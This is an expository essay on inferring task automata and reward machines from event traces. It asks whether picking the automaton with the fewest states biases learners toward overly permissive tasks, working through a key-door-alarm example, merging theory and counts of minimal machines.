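# Fewest-state task automata and the bias toward permissive tasks

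## Task automata and the rule of fewest states

A task automaton is a finite-state machine that describes a task as a pattern of events over time. It has a handful of states, each standing for a stage of the task, and every event either moves it to another state or leaves it where it is. Researchers use these machines mostly in reinforcement learning, where a program (the agent) tries out actions in an environment and learns from a numerical reward which actions to take. In many tasks the reward depends on what happened earlier in the attempt. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard example, a grid of rooms in which the agent must visit a coffee machine and then an office. The agent is rewarded at the office only if it has already been to the coffee machine, so its position alone does not determine the reward.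 A machine with one state for "no coffee yet" and another for "has coffee" records whether the agent has made that earlier visit.

Either a person writes a task automaton by hand or a program infers it from recorded attempts. Such programs often look for the automaton with the fewest states that agrees with those attempts. One worry is that this rule produces tasks that permit too much.

### A task as a machine that reads events

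A labelling function extracts high-level events, such as "picked up the key", from each step of the agent's behaviour, and the inferring program (the learner) works from these events. An *event trace* is the finite sequence of events from one attempt. In the literature, a step can have several events or none, and learners commonly delete the empty steps, but one event per step is enough here.

In one example task, three events can occur: the agent gets a key (k), tries a door (d) or trips an alarm (x). The agent must get the key and then open the door, and it fails permanently if it trips the alarm before opening the door. The trace kd (k, then d) succeeds. So does dkd, because trying the door without the key has no effect. The trace xkd fails.

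A *deterministic finite automaton* (DFA) captures this. It consists of a finite set of states, a start state, a set of accepting states, and a transition function that maps a state and an event to exactly one next state. To judge a trace, begin at the start state, follow one transition per event, and accept if the last state is an accepting one. For the key-door-alarm task the machine has four states, of which only "done" is accepting:

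| State | on k | on d | on x |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| start | has key | start | dead |
| has key | has key | done | dead |
| done | done | done | done |
| dead | dead | dead | dead |

The *language* of a DFA is the set of all traces it accepts. Here it consists of every trace in which a d follows a k, with no x before the first such d. The state "Dead" is a *dead state*, meaning that no continuation from it leads to acceptance.

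This DFA is *complete* because every state has a transition for every event. A *partial* DFA lacks some transitions and rejects any trace that needs one of them. If we delete "dead" and the two x transitions leading to it, we get a partial DFA with three states and the same language. So to interpret a state count, we need to know whether the DFA is complete or partial.

A *reward machine* gives an output on every transition instead of a verdict at the end. *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Gavran and colleagues, 2019) defines it as a Mealy machine (a machine with outputs on its transitions) whose outputs are real numbers. The example becomes a reward machine if it outputs 1 on the step from "has key" to "done" and 0 on every other step. The trace dkd then yields the rewards 0, 0, 1, and xkd yields 0, 0, 0.

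The closest published example to this one is in Furelos-Blanco, Law and colleagues (2020), *Induction and Exploitation of Subgoal Automata for Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent must bring coffee to an office, and it fails for good if it steps on a decoration and breaks it. Their minimal machine for the task also has four states: start, has coffee, accepting and rejecting. Their formalism sorts traces into goal, dead-end and incomplete traces, and a dead-end trace must finish in the rejecting state. A plain DFA can only accept or reject, so it rejects both dead-end and incomplete traces.

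### From a sample to a machine

Suppose the learner has a sample of three attempts, of which kd and dkd succeeded and xkd did not. If the sample also records whether the task was complete after every event, the learner can count each shorter beginning (the empty trace, k, d, dk, x and xk) as a rejected trace. Parac and colleagues give their learner similar unfinished beginnings, partly to help "prevent overgeneralisation".

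A machine is *consistent* with the sample if its output matches every label in it. A consistent DFA accepts all the positive examples and rejects all the negative ones. A consistent reward machine reproduces the exact reward sequence of every trace.

One consistent machine, the *prefix tree*, is always easy to build. It has one state for each distinct beginning of a sample trace. Here that gives nine states (the empty trace, k, d, x, kd, dk, xk, dkd, xkd), and the two reached by kd and dkd are accepting. Read as a partial DFA, the tree accepts only those two traces.

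*Merging* is how a learner gets from there to something more general. It replaces two states by one that has the behaviour of both. Take the start state and the state reached by d:

1. In the tree, a d transition led from the first of these to the second. They are now the same state, so the transition leaves it and returns to it. This is a loop on d.
2. The merged state has two k transitions, one to the state for k and one to the state for dk. A deterministic machine can have only one, so those two states must merge as well. von Berg and Aichernig (2025), in *Extending AALpy with Passive Learning*, call this an implied merge.
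3. The state that results has two d transitions, to the states for kd and dkd. These merge too. Both are accepting, so there is no conflict.

Six states remain. The machine now accepts kd preceded by any number of d's (kd, dkd, ddkd and so on), whereas the tree accepted only two traces. The generalisation is right here, since the true task also ignores a door tried without the key. *Benchmarking State-Merging Algorithms for Learning Regular Languages* (Soubki and Heinz, 2023) works through an equally small tree, built from the accepted strings aa and b and the rejected string ba. A single merge there also creates a self-loop, so the machine goes from accepting finitely many strings to infinitely many.

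Suppose the learner tries to merge the start state with the state reached by x. This would put a loop on x at the start state, so the alarm would have no effect. The learner would then also have to merge the states for xk and k, and after them the states for xkd and kd. The state for xkd is rejecting and the state for kd is accepting, so they cannot be merged. The learner therefore keeps the start state and the state reached by x separate.

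Only the trace xkd keeps the state for x from merging with the start state. If the agent had given up as soon as the alarm went off, the third attempt would have been just x. The state for x would then be an ordinary rejecting state with the same label as the start state, and the two would merge. The learned machine would ignore the alarm, even though the alarm ruined an attempt in the sample. The three-way labelling of Furelos-Blanco and colleagues would block this particular merge, because x would be a dead-end trace and the start state cannot be the rejecting state.

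### The fewest states, and why learners look for them

A machine is *minimal* for a sample if no consistent machine of the same kind has fewer states. The textbook definition instead assumes that the language is already known. Berstel, Boasson and colleagues (2011), in *Minimization of automata*, call a DFA minimal when any two of its states differ in their "future", the set of continuations that lead from the state to acceptance. The four-state machine above passes this test because the start state needs a k and then a d, "has key" needs only a d, "done" needs nothing, and "dead" accepts no continuation. For a known language, the minimal DFA is unique, and shrinking a larger machine down to it leaves the language unchanged. With a finite sample, several machines can tie for the fewest states while accepting different languages, and shrinking a machine can change its language.

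Any complete DFA consistent with the attempts kd, dkd and xkd needs at least three states: the start state, the state after k and the state after kd. Only the last is accepting, and the first two differ because d succeeds only from the state after k. In a three-state machine, x from the start cannot lead to the accepting state, since x alone did not complete the task, or back to the start, since xkd would then succeed. It must therefore lead to the state after k, as if the alarm were a key. Because xkd must fail, k must lead from there back to the start. The sample never uses the other four transitions (x from the state after k, and all three events after kd). Each can go to any of the three states, so 81 machines tie for the minimum. All of them accept xd, "alarm, door", and reject kkd, in which the agent picks up the key twice. The true task has four states, so it is not among them.

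With results like this available, why look for the smallest machine at all? The usual reasons are these:

- Simplicity as a guard against memorising. Xu and colleagues describe the minimality requirement as an Occam's razor strategy, and their proof that the agent ends up with an optimal policy relies on it.
- Readability. Hammerschmidt, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Interpreting Finite Automata for Sequential Data*, count the graphical form of automata and the ease of checking their computation by hand among the things that make them interpretable, and both are worth more with four states than with forty.
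- Cheaper learning. The algorithm QRM (Q-learning for reward machines) learns a separate value function, an estimate of future reward for each action, for every state of the machine, as *Reward Machines* (2020) explains, so fewer states mean fewer functions to learn.

None of these reasons implies that the smallest machine is the true one. The first also depends on clean data. A machine that has to fit noisy rewards exactly tends to become impractically large, according to *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025), because it fits the noise too.

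Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues (2021) raise a different objection in *Learning Reward Machines*. In their test environment, pressing a button makes a cookie appear in one of two rooms, and the agent sees only the room it is in. The smallest machine that reproduces the rewards gives a reward of 1 whenever the agent eats a cookie. This machine doesn't help the agent find the cookie, because it doesn't record whether the agent has pressed the button or which room it has already checked. I take this to be an objection to using small machines as memory. It leaves open whether they describe the task too loosely.

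Finding the smallest consistent machine is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently on every sample. Learners that find the exact minimum use a general-purpose solver. Xu and colleagues encode whether a consistent machine with k states exists as a propositional formula, and raise k from 1 until a solver finds a solution. State-merging algorithms are faster, but they merge greedily and don't guarantee the minimum. Some learners minimise a related quantity instead. The one in Parac and colleagues minimises the length of a logic program plus a penalty for each example the program fails to cover.

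### What it means for a learned task to be too loose

Languages are sets, so set inclusion gives an exact way to compare a learned task with the true one. T denotes the language of the true task, and H denotes the language of the learned machine.

- H is more *permissive* than T if it contains all of T and at least one further trace. Take the three-state machine that waits for a k, then for a d, and ignores every other event. It accepts everything the key-door-alarm task accepts, and also xkd.
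- H is more *restrictive* than T if it contains only part of T. The prefix tree, which accepts just kd and dkd, is an example.
- H and T are *incomparable* if each contains a trace that the other lacks. All 81 smallest machines for the sample kd, dkd, xkd are of this kind, since they accept xd and reject kkd.

The claim under examination is that, given a finite sample of traces from a task, a consistent machine with the fewest states tends to accept a strictly larger language than the task's. The 81 machines already show that this does not always happen.

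There are three views on whether choosing the automaton with the fewest states biases a learner toward permissive tasks. The first is that it does, because merging states allows orders of events that nobody observed, and a dead state disappears unless an example forces the learner to keep it. The second is that having fewer states doesn't consistently make a task looser or stricter, so a machine with too few states may be too strict, too loose or simply wrong. The third is that learned tasks do come out loose, but that this is desirable because a learner should not forbid what its data give it no reason to forbid.

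## The case that fewer states means a looser task

The view that small automata permit too much starts from the theorem that merging an automaton's states produces one that accepts every trace the original accepted, and usually more. A learner that starts from the prefix tree and merges towards the fewest states can therefore only loosen the task. Also, if the sample contains only successes, the smallest complete DFA has a single state and accepts everything. A rule such as "the alarm ruins the attempt" needs a dead state, which no successful attempt ever visits, so a learner that minimises states will leave it out unless the sample includes failed attempts that require it.

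### Merging never removes an accepted trace

In *What is the search space of Regular Inference?*, Dupont, Miclet and Vidal (1994) described inferring an automaton as searching through the machines that merging can produce from a set of accepted traces. Dupont and Miclet (1998) explained the same theory at greater length in *Inférence grammaticale régulière* and credited its underlying theorem to a 1975 paper by Fu and Booth.

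The theorem concerns the *quotient* of an automaton. Take an automaton A and sort its states into blocks, so that each state belongs to exactly one block. The quotient has one state per block, and these rules fix the rest:

- Its start state is the block that contains A's start state.
- A block is accepting if at least one state in it is accepting.
- A transition on an event leads from block B to block C if A has a transition on that event from some state in B to some state in C.

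The quotient accepts every trace that A accepts. When A accepts a trace, it passes through a sequence of states from its start state to an accepting state. If we replace each state in the sequence by its block, the first block is the quotient's start state, each step to the next block is a quotient transition on the same event, and the last block is accepting. So the quotient accepts the trace.

Each implied merge that restores determinism is one more quotient, so the theorem applies again and the accepted traces still survive.

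The quotient can accept traces that the original automaton rejects, because a path can enter a block at one of its states and leave from another. The prefix tree for the single trace kd has three states, reached by the empty trace, k and kd. Merging the first two gives a block with a loop on k and a transition on d to the accepting state. The machine now accepts d alone, so the agent no longer needs the key. A block is also accepting if any of its states is. If the learner merges the start state with the state after kd, the machine accepts the empty trace, and the agent succeeds by doing nothing.

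In the 1994 paper these quotients form a lattice. The machine at the bottom accepts only the sample, and the one at the top has a single state and accepts every trace over the sample's events. Each step up joins two blocks, so the state count falls by one while the language stays the same or grows. Even small samples give very large lattices. Dupont and Miclet put the number of ways to divide 30 states into blocks at about 8.5 × 10²³.

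Rejected traces limit how far a learner can generalise. Dupont and Miclet define a *border set*, which contains the machines that still reject every rejected trace but would accept one of them after any further merge. The smallest consistent DFA is the smallest DFA in this set, because if it could take one more merge and stay deterministic and consistent, the result would be a smaller consistent DFA. This is probably the best single argument that fewer states means a looser task, since a learner that minimises states always generalises as far as the sample allows.

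Common merging algorithms have the same tendency built in. RPNI (Regular Positive and Negative Inference), as Soubki and Heinz describe it, tries to merge each new state with the states it has already kept. It keeps the new state separate only if every such merge would combine an accepting state with a rejecting one, so it can merge states without any evidence that they are equivalent.

The theorem, however, orders machines only along a single route up the lattice. It doesn't determine whether a five-state machine accepts more than a three-state one if neither is a quotient of the other. It also compares each machine with the prefix tree, which is far stricter than the true task, so a learner has to loosen the tree to get anything right. The merge that made the learner ignore a door tried without the key was a correct loosening. Soubki and Heinz recall a standard result that for every language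 a finite automaton can accept, some finite set of accepted traces has a prefix tree whose states can be merged into exactly the right machine. The hard part is knowing which states to merge. The theorem shows that merging moves a learner toward looser machines, but whether it goes too far depends on the rejected traces that stop it.

### With successes only, one state is enough

If the sample has no rejected traces, no merge ever fails, because a merge can fail only by making the machine accept a trace it should reject. The smallest complete DFA then has one accepting state with a loop on every event. Roy, Gaglione and colleagues (2022) call this the trivial model in *Learning Interpretable Temporal Properties from Positive Examples Only*, and Bordais and Neider (2025) note in *Learning DFAs from Positive Examples Only via Word Counting* that it fits any set of accepted traces while giving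 no insight into them. Limiting the number of states doesn't help, since one state satisfies every limit. Learners that use only accepted traces therefore add a preference for tight languages, as *Inferring DFA without Negative Examples* (2019) proposed.

More successful traces don't help either. If the learned language strictly contains the true one, the learned machine accepts every trace the true task accepts, so no successful trace can contradict it, as Dupont and Miclet point out.

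They connect this with a theorem Gold proved in 1967. A learner reads accepted traces one at a time and proposes a language after each, and it succeeds if from some point on it always proposes the right one. Gold showed that no learner can succeed on every language in a class if the class includes all the finite languages and at least one infinite one. The languages of DFAs form such a class. The idea of the proof is to suppose that a learner always succeeds and show it a few traces from the infinite language, over and over. These traces might be the whole of a finite language, so at some point the learner must propose exactly that set. We then add another trace and repeat until it proposes the larger set. If we continue this way, the learner eventually sees every trace of the infinite language but never stops changing its answer.

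Gold's theorem covers all learners but doesn't specify whether they fail by being too strict or too loose. A learner that always proposes exactly the traces it has seen fails by being too strict. The learner that minimises states always fails by being too loose, unless the true task accepts everything.

Roy and colleagues argue that learners outside reinforcement learning often see only successes. An observer of a black-box system sees only what the system does, and to observe forbidden behaviour from a medical device or a self-driving car, someone might have to injure a patient or hit a pedestrian. A reinforcement learner also sees failures, because it fails often while it explores. Even one success gives it rejected traces if the sample records after every event whether the task is complete. For example, the successful trace kd also supplies the empty trace and k as rejected traces.

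Those two rejected traces force a second state, but they don't make the key a requirement. Sixteen two-state machines fit this sample, one for each way to set the four transitions that the sample never uses. In all sixteen, k leads from the start state back to itself and d leads to the accepting state, so d alone is accepted. The smallest machine will require the key first only if the agent has tried the door without it and the sample records that d did not succeed.

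### A permanent prohibition needs a state that no success visits

The key rule and the alarm rule are both prohibitions, but they take up states in different ways. An agent that tries the door too early can still fetch the key, so the machine only has to keep the start state separate from the state after k, and a successful attempt passes through both. Setting off the alarm is a permanent failure, so a complete DFA can forbid it only by sending the agent to a dead state.

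A short argument shows why a learner that minimises states tends to lose such a rule:

1. Take any consistent complete DFA that has a dead state, and delete that state.
2. Point every transition that led into it at some other state.
3. No accepted trace ever used those transitions, since a run that enters a dead state can't end in acceptance. The machine therefore still accepts every accepted trace in the sample.
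4. The machine now has one state fewer. If it also still rejects every rejected trace, the original machine was not the smallest.

A smallest machine can therefore contain a dead state only if *every* way of redirecting the transitions into it would make the machine accept some rejected trace. If the agent never tripped the alarm, no trace in the sample uses the transition from the alarm to the dead state, so the dead state can be removed without accepting any rejected trace. The same holds for any other hazard the agent happened to avoid.

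Merging states using only accepted traces gives a similar result for a different reason. Dupont and Miclet prove that this merging can produce exactly those machines in which each transition is used by at least one accepted trace in the sample and each accepting state is where at least one of those traces ends. No accepted trace can pass through a dead state, so none of these machines has a transition into one.

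But these quotients may be partial, so they can prohibit an event without a dead state. If the alarm x occurs in no accepted trace, then no quotient has a transition on x, and every quotient rejects any trace containing it. *Behavior-based model construction*, an article on inferring models from observed runs, describes both effects. Merging states over-approximates the part of the system that the learner has observed, while the model omits unobserved behaviour entirely. The article concludes that "safety cannot be guaranteed in any direction." The dead-state argument therefore applies fully only to complete machines.

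### Counting the smallest machines for one sample

We can't tell from these arguments how often the smallest machine is more permissive than the true task, but we can count for the key-door-alarm task. The figures from here on are original calculations, not published results, and the steps are short enough to check by hand.

Let the sample have one accepted trace, kd, and three rejected ones, the empty trace, k and d. A complete DFA again needs three states to fit it: the start state, the state after k and the accepting state after kd. Call them "start", "middle" and "end". The sample fixes the transition on k from start to middle and the one on d from middle to end. This leaves the following choices:

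- d from start can go to start or middle, but not to end, because the sample rejects d. That gives 2 options.
- x from start, k from middle and x from middle can each go anywhere, which gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 options.
- k, d and x from end can also go anywhere, which gives another 27.

This gives 2 × 27 × 27 = 1,458 machines. The three states always have different futures, so each machine is the minimal one for its language, and no two accept the same language.

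All three states lie on the accepted run of kd, so none of the 1,458 machines has a dead state, and the agent can always still complete the task after an alarm. An alarm at the start has no effect in 486 of the machines, has the same effect as a key in another 486, and completes the task in the remaining 486.

It is tempting to conclude that all 1,458 are too permissive, but by the definition in terms of set inclusion most are not. A machine has to meet these conditions to accept everything the true task accepts:

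- All three transitions from end return to end, because the true task stays done whatever happens afterwards. Only 1 of the 27 options does this.
- The transition on k from middle stays in middle or goes to end. If it went back to start, the machine would reject kkd. That leaves 2 options.
- The transition on d from start may take either of its 2 options, and the two alarm transitions may take any of their 9.

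That gives 1 × 2 × 2 × 9 = 36 machines. The true task needs four states, so none of them matches it exactly, and all 36 accept strictly more. No machine accepts only part of the true task, because each one accepts some trace that begins with x, which the true task rejects. The other 1,422 machines are incomparable with the true task, because they also reject some trace that it accepts. In 1,404 of them, success doesn't last, and the machine rejects at least one of kdk, kdd and kdx. In the remaining 18, success lasts, but the machine rejects kkd.

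About 2.5 per cent of the smallest machines are more permissive than the task, so the claim that fewer states means a looser task does badly here as a general statement about languages. It fails mostly because of what the machines do after the task is complete. If the attempt ends there, as it does in many environments, the transitions from end are never used and the 1,458 machines reduce to 54 distinct ones. Of these, 36 (two thirds) are more permissive than the true task, 18 (the ones that reject kkd) are incomparable with it, and none is more restrictive.

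The counts also depend on whether the DFA must be complete. If the learner searches among partial DFAs, three states are enough for the true task. The same sample then fits 12,288 three-state machines, or 192 if attempts end when the task is done. Of those 192, one is the true task, 63 are more permissive and 5 are more restrictive. The alarm rule no longer requires an extra state, but the sample does not rule out machines that lack it. Only 12 of the 192 have no alarm transition from either the start or middle state.

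### How many rejected traces the alarm rule takes

If the agent trips the alarm and the sample records this as the rejected trace xkd, three states are still enough, because the alarm can act as a key and k can lead from the middle state back to the start, as in the 81 machines for the earlier sample. Altogether, 540 three-state machines fit the enlarged sample.

None of the 540 machines is more permissive than the true task. A three-state machine that accepts everything the task accepts must stay in end once it gets there, and k must never take it from middle back to start. Such a machine accepts xkd whichever state the alarm leads to, but the sample now rules that out. All 540 are therefore incomparable with the true task. The single failed attempt has made the smallest machines wrongly stricter about the key, but they still let the agent recover from the alarm.

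If x and xd are also rejected traces, the learner must add a fourth state for the alarm at the start to lead to. The alarm can't lead back to start, because xkd would succeed. It can't lead to middle, because xd would succeed, or to end, because x would. The fourth state doesn't have to be the dead state, because the sample only requires the machine to reject x, xd and xkd. For example, k could lead from it back to start, so that xkkd succeeds and the agent only needs an extra key after the alarm.

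The number of four-state machines that fit is much larger, since each unused transition has four possible targets:

- d from start can go to any of the three rejecting states, and so can d from the new state. That gives 3 × 3 options.
- k and x from middle, k and x from end, and x from the new state can go anywhere, which gives 4⁵ options.
- k from the new state and d from end depend on each other, because xkd must fail. Of their 16 combinations, 11 are allowed.

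The total is 9 × 1,024 × 11 = 101,376 machines. The new state is dead in 3,072 of them, or one in 33, and exactly one of them is the true task.

To force the new state to be dead, the sample must rule out every exit from it. Ten rejected traces are enough: x itself, and the nine traces that consist of x, then any one of the three events, then nothing, d or kd. If an event led from the new state to end, the trace that stops there would succeed. If it led to middle, the trace that continues with d would succeed, and if it led to start, the one that continues with kd would. These ten traces determine only what the alarm does at the start. Three more rejected traces, kx, kxd and kxkd, determine what it does once the agent has the key.

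The table shows how the smallest complete machines change as the sample grows. The accepted trace is always kd, and each row includes the rejected traces from the rows above. For the last three columns, the attempt ends at its first success.

| Rejected traces added | States | Smallest machines | More permissive | More restrictive | Machines if success ends the attempt | More permissive | More restrictive |
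| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| empty trace, k | 2 | 16 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| d | 3 | 1,458 | 36 | 0 | 54 | 36 | 0 |
| xkd | 3 | 540 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| x, xd | 4 | 101,376 | 383 | 383 | 1,152 | 383 | 5 |
| the other traces with an alarm (10) | 4 | 768 | 3 | 383 | 12 | 3 | 5 |

The true task is one of the machines in each of the last two rows, and the other machines not listed under either heading are incomparable with it. The two 383s in the fifth row are a coincidence. In most of the restrictive machines in that row, success doesn't last. Only 5 remain if the attempt ends at success, so permissive errors are then far more common than restrictive ones. Once thirteen rejected traces have fully determined the alarm rule, restrictive errors are slightly more common.

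This is one small task with three events, and a different task would give different proportions. But the reason a permanent prohibition takes many examples to learn applies to other tasks too. A rejected trace shows that one particular sequence fails, while a permanent prohibition means that every continuation fails. A finite sample can establish that only with the help of the limit on states, by eliminating the alternatives one at a time. More informative labels, such as the dead-end label of Furelos-Blanco and colleagues, greatly reduce the number of examples needed.

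The software models in *The QSM Algorithm and Its Application to Software Behavior Model Induction* (Dupont, Lambeau and colleagues, 2008) have the same problem in a more realistic setting. The learner works from scenarios that a user marks as desired or forbidden. In the running example, a train's doors must stay closed while it moves, and the user conveys this with a forbidden scenario in which the train starts and the doors then open. All the states in these machines are accepting, so a prohibition is represented by a missing transition.

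The forbidden scenario covers only doors that open immediately after the train starts. In a desired scenario, a passenger in the moving train presses the alarm button, and the controller stops the train before it opens the doors. A two-state machine, which the paper doesn't report, fits both scenarios. In the state "moving" the doors can't open, but pressing the button leads back to "stopped", where they can. This machine would let the doors open in a moving train as soon as somebody pressed the button.

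Dupont and colleagues deal with this in two ways. Their learner generates new scenarios for the user to classify, which adds rejected traces where the sample has gaps. The user can also state a goal such as "doors stay closed while the train is moving", and the learner then does not merge states that the goal distinguishes. This guarantees that the model is consistent with the goal, even if no scenario violated it. I think the need for such constraints supports the claim about small machines, because the examples and the preference for fewer states don't supply them.

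### Which prohibitions are lost

A learner that minimises a complete DFA preserves prohibitions that the agent can recover from violating, provided that its traces include a case where the prohibition affected the outcome. The single rejected trace d was enough to preserve the rule about the key. The learner can lose permanent prohibitions, however. Such a rule disappears if the agent never met the hazard or stopped as soon as it did. It can also disappear after several recorded failures if a machine that is no larger explains those failures in another way.

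The state count works against a permanent prohibition only while the machine has no dead state. Once rejected traces have forced one into the machine, further prohibitions can use it without any extra state. For example, in the four-state machines where the alarm at the start is fatal, the sample with x, xd and xkd allows the alarm transition from the middle state to go to any of the four states. One in four of these machines therefore forbids the alarm there, even though no rejected trace has the agent tripping it while holding the key. The same would be true of a second hazard, such as a trapdoor, that the agent had never touched. Minimizing the number of states doesn't settle these cases, so what the learned task forbids depends on how the solver breaks ties or on the default for transitions that no trace in the data uses.

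## The case that state count has no direction

The merging theorem and the dead-state argument both treat accepting and rejecting differently. The theorem starts from a tree that rejects every trace outside the sample, and the dead-state argument concerns rules that forbid something. A state count treats the two the same, because an accepting state and a rejecting state each add one. On the opposing view, the count alone therefore can't bias a learner toward loose or strict tasks. If learned tasks do come out loose, the cause must be the mix of labels in the sample, the convention for counting states, the default for transitions the data never used, or the kind of task.

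### Swapping accept and reject

Swapping the accepting and rejecting states of a complete DFA, while keeping its start state and transitions, leaves the number of states unchanged. Each trace still ends in the same state but gets the opposite verdict, so the new DFA accepts the *complement* of the original language, which is the set of all traces the original DFA rejected. *Operations on Automata with All States Final* (2014) gives the standard form of this result, in which the swap turns the minimal complete DFA of a language into a minimal DFA of its complement.

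The swap also works on a learner's data:

1. Swap the labels in the sample, so that accepted traces become rejected ones and rejected traces become accepted ones.
2. A complete DFA fits the original sample exactly when its swapped version fits the swapped sample.
3. The two versions are the same size. Both samples therefore need the same number of states, and each smallest machine for one sample is the swapped version of a smallest machine for the other.
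4. Suppose that a smallest machine accepts everything the true task accepts, and also a trace w that the task rejects. Its swapped version rejects everything that the complementary task rejects, and also rejects w, which the complementary task accepts. A machine that was too permissive has become one that is too restrictive.

The key-door-alarm task has such a counterpart, the task of a guard who wants to keep the agent out. The guard's task accepts every trace in which the agent does not complete its task. In the guard's sample, kd is rejected, and the empty trace, k and d are accepted. The earlier tally of 1,458 smallest machines carries over with restrictive and permissive swapped, so 36 are more restrictive than the guard's task and none is more permissive.

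This does not contradict the merging theorem, which assumes that a merged state accepts if any of its members does. Suppose instead that the learner starts from a tree of the rejected traces, a merged state rejects if any of its members does, and missing transitions accept. Every merge then keeps all the rejected traces and may add new ones, so merging toward the fewest states can only tighten the task. The starting tree and the rule for merged states determine whether merging loosens or tightens the task, and the number of states falls by the same amount either way.

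The proof covers the whole set of smallest machines, not the particular one a solver returns. For example, a solver might use one variable per state to record whether the state accepts, and set undecided variables to false. It would then make a state rejecting wherever the sample left the choice open, which would favor strict tasks for a reason unrelated to size. Errors on a given task may also be unbalanced, since the proof shows only that an imbalance needs a cause other than the number of states.

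### One button, two tasks

One event, a button press (p), is enough to see the symmetry at work. The arithmetic here is again original.

Suppose the task is to press the button exactly once. In the sample, p is accepted, and the empty trace and pp are rejected. One state can't fit both labels, so the smallest complete DFA has at least two. With two states, the start state rejects and p leads from it to the accepting state. A second press must lead back to the start state, the only rejecting state, because pp is rejected. This is the only two-state DFA that fits the sample. It accepts any odd number of presses, including ppp, so it is more permissive than the true task.

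Now suppose the task is to press the button any number of times except once. The labels swap, so the empty trace and pp succeed and p fails. The only two-state machine that fits these labels accepts any even number of presses. It rejects ppp, which the true task accepts, so it is more restrictive than the task. In both examples, the learned machine has two states and the true task needs three.

The two tasks stay mirror images as the sample grows:

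| Numbers of presses in the sample | Smallest machines for "exactly once" | Smallest machines for "any number but one" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0, 1, 2 | accepts 1, 3, 5, … (too permissive) | rejects 1, 3, 5, … (too restrictive) |
| 0, 1, 2, 3 | the true task, or one that accepts 1, 4, 7, … (too permissive) | the true task, or one that rejects 1, 4, 7, … (too restrictive) |
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | the true task | the true task |

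In both columns the learner sees a short stretch of behaviour and the small machine repeats it in a cycle. This over-generalises, adding successes if the true task has only one success and failures if it has only one failure.

### Samples with one label, or mostly one

Just as successes alone give a smallest complete DFA that accepts everything, failures alone give one that rejects everything. It has a single rejecting state with a loop on every event. More failures never correct it, because it already rejects every trace, so only a success can show that it is too strict.

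A learner that reads only a task's rejected traces is in the same position as one that reads only the accepted traces of the complementary task. The complement of a DFA language is also a DFA language, so Gold's theorem also implies that no learner can learn every DFA language from rejected traces alone.

This case can arise in reinforcement learning, because a learner that hasn't completed its task yet has only failures to learn from. If it infers the task at that point by minimising states, it infers one that nobody can complete.

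Most samples have both labels in unequal amounts, and a calculation from a 1990s competition shows why the balance matters. *Results of the Abbadingo One DFA Learning Competition*, by Lang, Pearlmutter and Price, presents an algorithm called evidence-driven state merging (EDSM). When EDSM tries a merge, it also makes the merges that this one requires, and it compares labels wherever two labelled states meet. Each match adds one point to the merge's score, and any mismatch rules the merge out. Matching accepting labels add the same point as matching rejecting labels, so the score favours neither label.

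Lang and colleagues then estimate how many comparisons make a merge trustworthy. They assume that comparisons are independent and that each has a 50 per cent chance of exposing a wrong merge. On their smallest problems, with targets of about 64 states, ten comparisons per merge give 93 per cent confidence that every merge is right.

A 50 per cent chance makes sense if about half of the labels are rejecting. Suppose instead that a share r is rejecting, and that the labels that meet in a wrong merge are independent draws from this mix. Two labels then differ with probability 2r(1 − r), and the number of comparisons that gives the same assurance as ten balanced ones rises quickly:

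| Share of the rarer label | Chance that one comparison exposes a wrong merge | Comparisons needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 50% | 10 |
| 5% | 9.5% | 70 |
| 1% | about 2% | 347 |
| 0% | 0% | no number suffices |

The formula gives the same result for r and 1 − r, so a sample with 5 per cent failures is as bad as one with 5 per cent successes. In both cases wrong merges go undetected and traces outside the sample tend to get the more common label, so the errors are mostly permissive if successes dominate and mostly restrictive if failures do.

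### Prohibitions and goals

The kind of task can also set the direction. Consider the rule "never trip the alarm", with two events, k and x. The empty trace and k succeed, and x fails. Two states are enough for the true task, one for "no alarm yet" and a dead state. The sample fixes the transitions from the start state, where k loops and x leads to the rejecting state. It leaves open where k and x lead from there, so four machines tie:

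- One keeps both transitions in the rejecting state, and this is the true task.
- The other three let the agent return to the start state by one event or both. All three accept everything the true task accepts and more.

With the labels swapped, the task becomes "trip the alarm at least once", as in a test of the alarm system. Four machines again tie for the fewest states. One represents the true task, and the other three are more restrictive because they let a completed test become incomplete again.

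In both tasks the true machine is among the smallest, and its three rivals all err toward permission for the prohibition and toward strictness for the goal. Both samples are also natural, since an agent with a prohibition typically succeeds until it breaks the rule, and an agent with a goal typically fails until it reaches it. A learner that minimises states can therefore be expected to miss that failure is permanent in tasks that forbid something, and that success is permanent in tasks that set a goal.

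Neither loss matters if the attempt ends at the decisive event, because nothing can follow it. If attempts continue, two more traces are enough to rule out every task but the true one. For the prohibition, these are xk and xx, both rejected.

### What a missing transition costs

The symmetry holds for complete DFAs but breaks for partial ones, in which a missing transition rejects and no state represents that rejection. As *Operations on Automata with All States Final* points out, one has to add the dead state before making the swap.

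*Incomplete Transition Complexity of Basic Operations on Finite Languages* (2013) distinguishes two counts of a language's states. The *state complexity* is the number of states in the language's minimal complete DFA. The *incomplete state complexity* is the number in its minimal DFA when transitions may be missing, which leaves out the dead state. A minimal DFA has at most one dead state, so the counts differ by at most one, but that difference can change which machines are smallest.

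The button tasks show the effect. "Exactly once" has a dead state, which the agent enters by pressing twice, so a partial DFA for it needs only two states. On the sample of zero, one and two presses, the true task then ties with "an odd number of presses", which also needs two. "Any number but one" has no dead state, because every press after the first leads to success. It needs three states under either count, and the smallest machine that fits its sample is still "an even number of presses". Partial counting therefore lowers the state count of tasks in which failure is permanent, but not of tasks in which success is permanent. A convention in which missing transitions accept would favour "any number but one" instead.

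Under partial counting, a rule such as "never x" adds no states. If we know only that kd succeeds, the smallest partial DFA has one accepting state with loops on k and d. It may lack a transition on x, which forbids the alarm, or have a loop on x, which permits it. Both machines have the same number of states, so minimizing states favors neither. A learner that merges states of the prefix tree will forbid the alarm, since merging never adds an event that the tree lacks.

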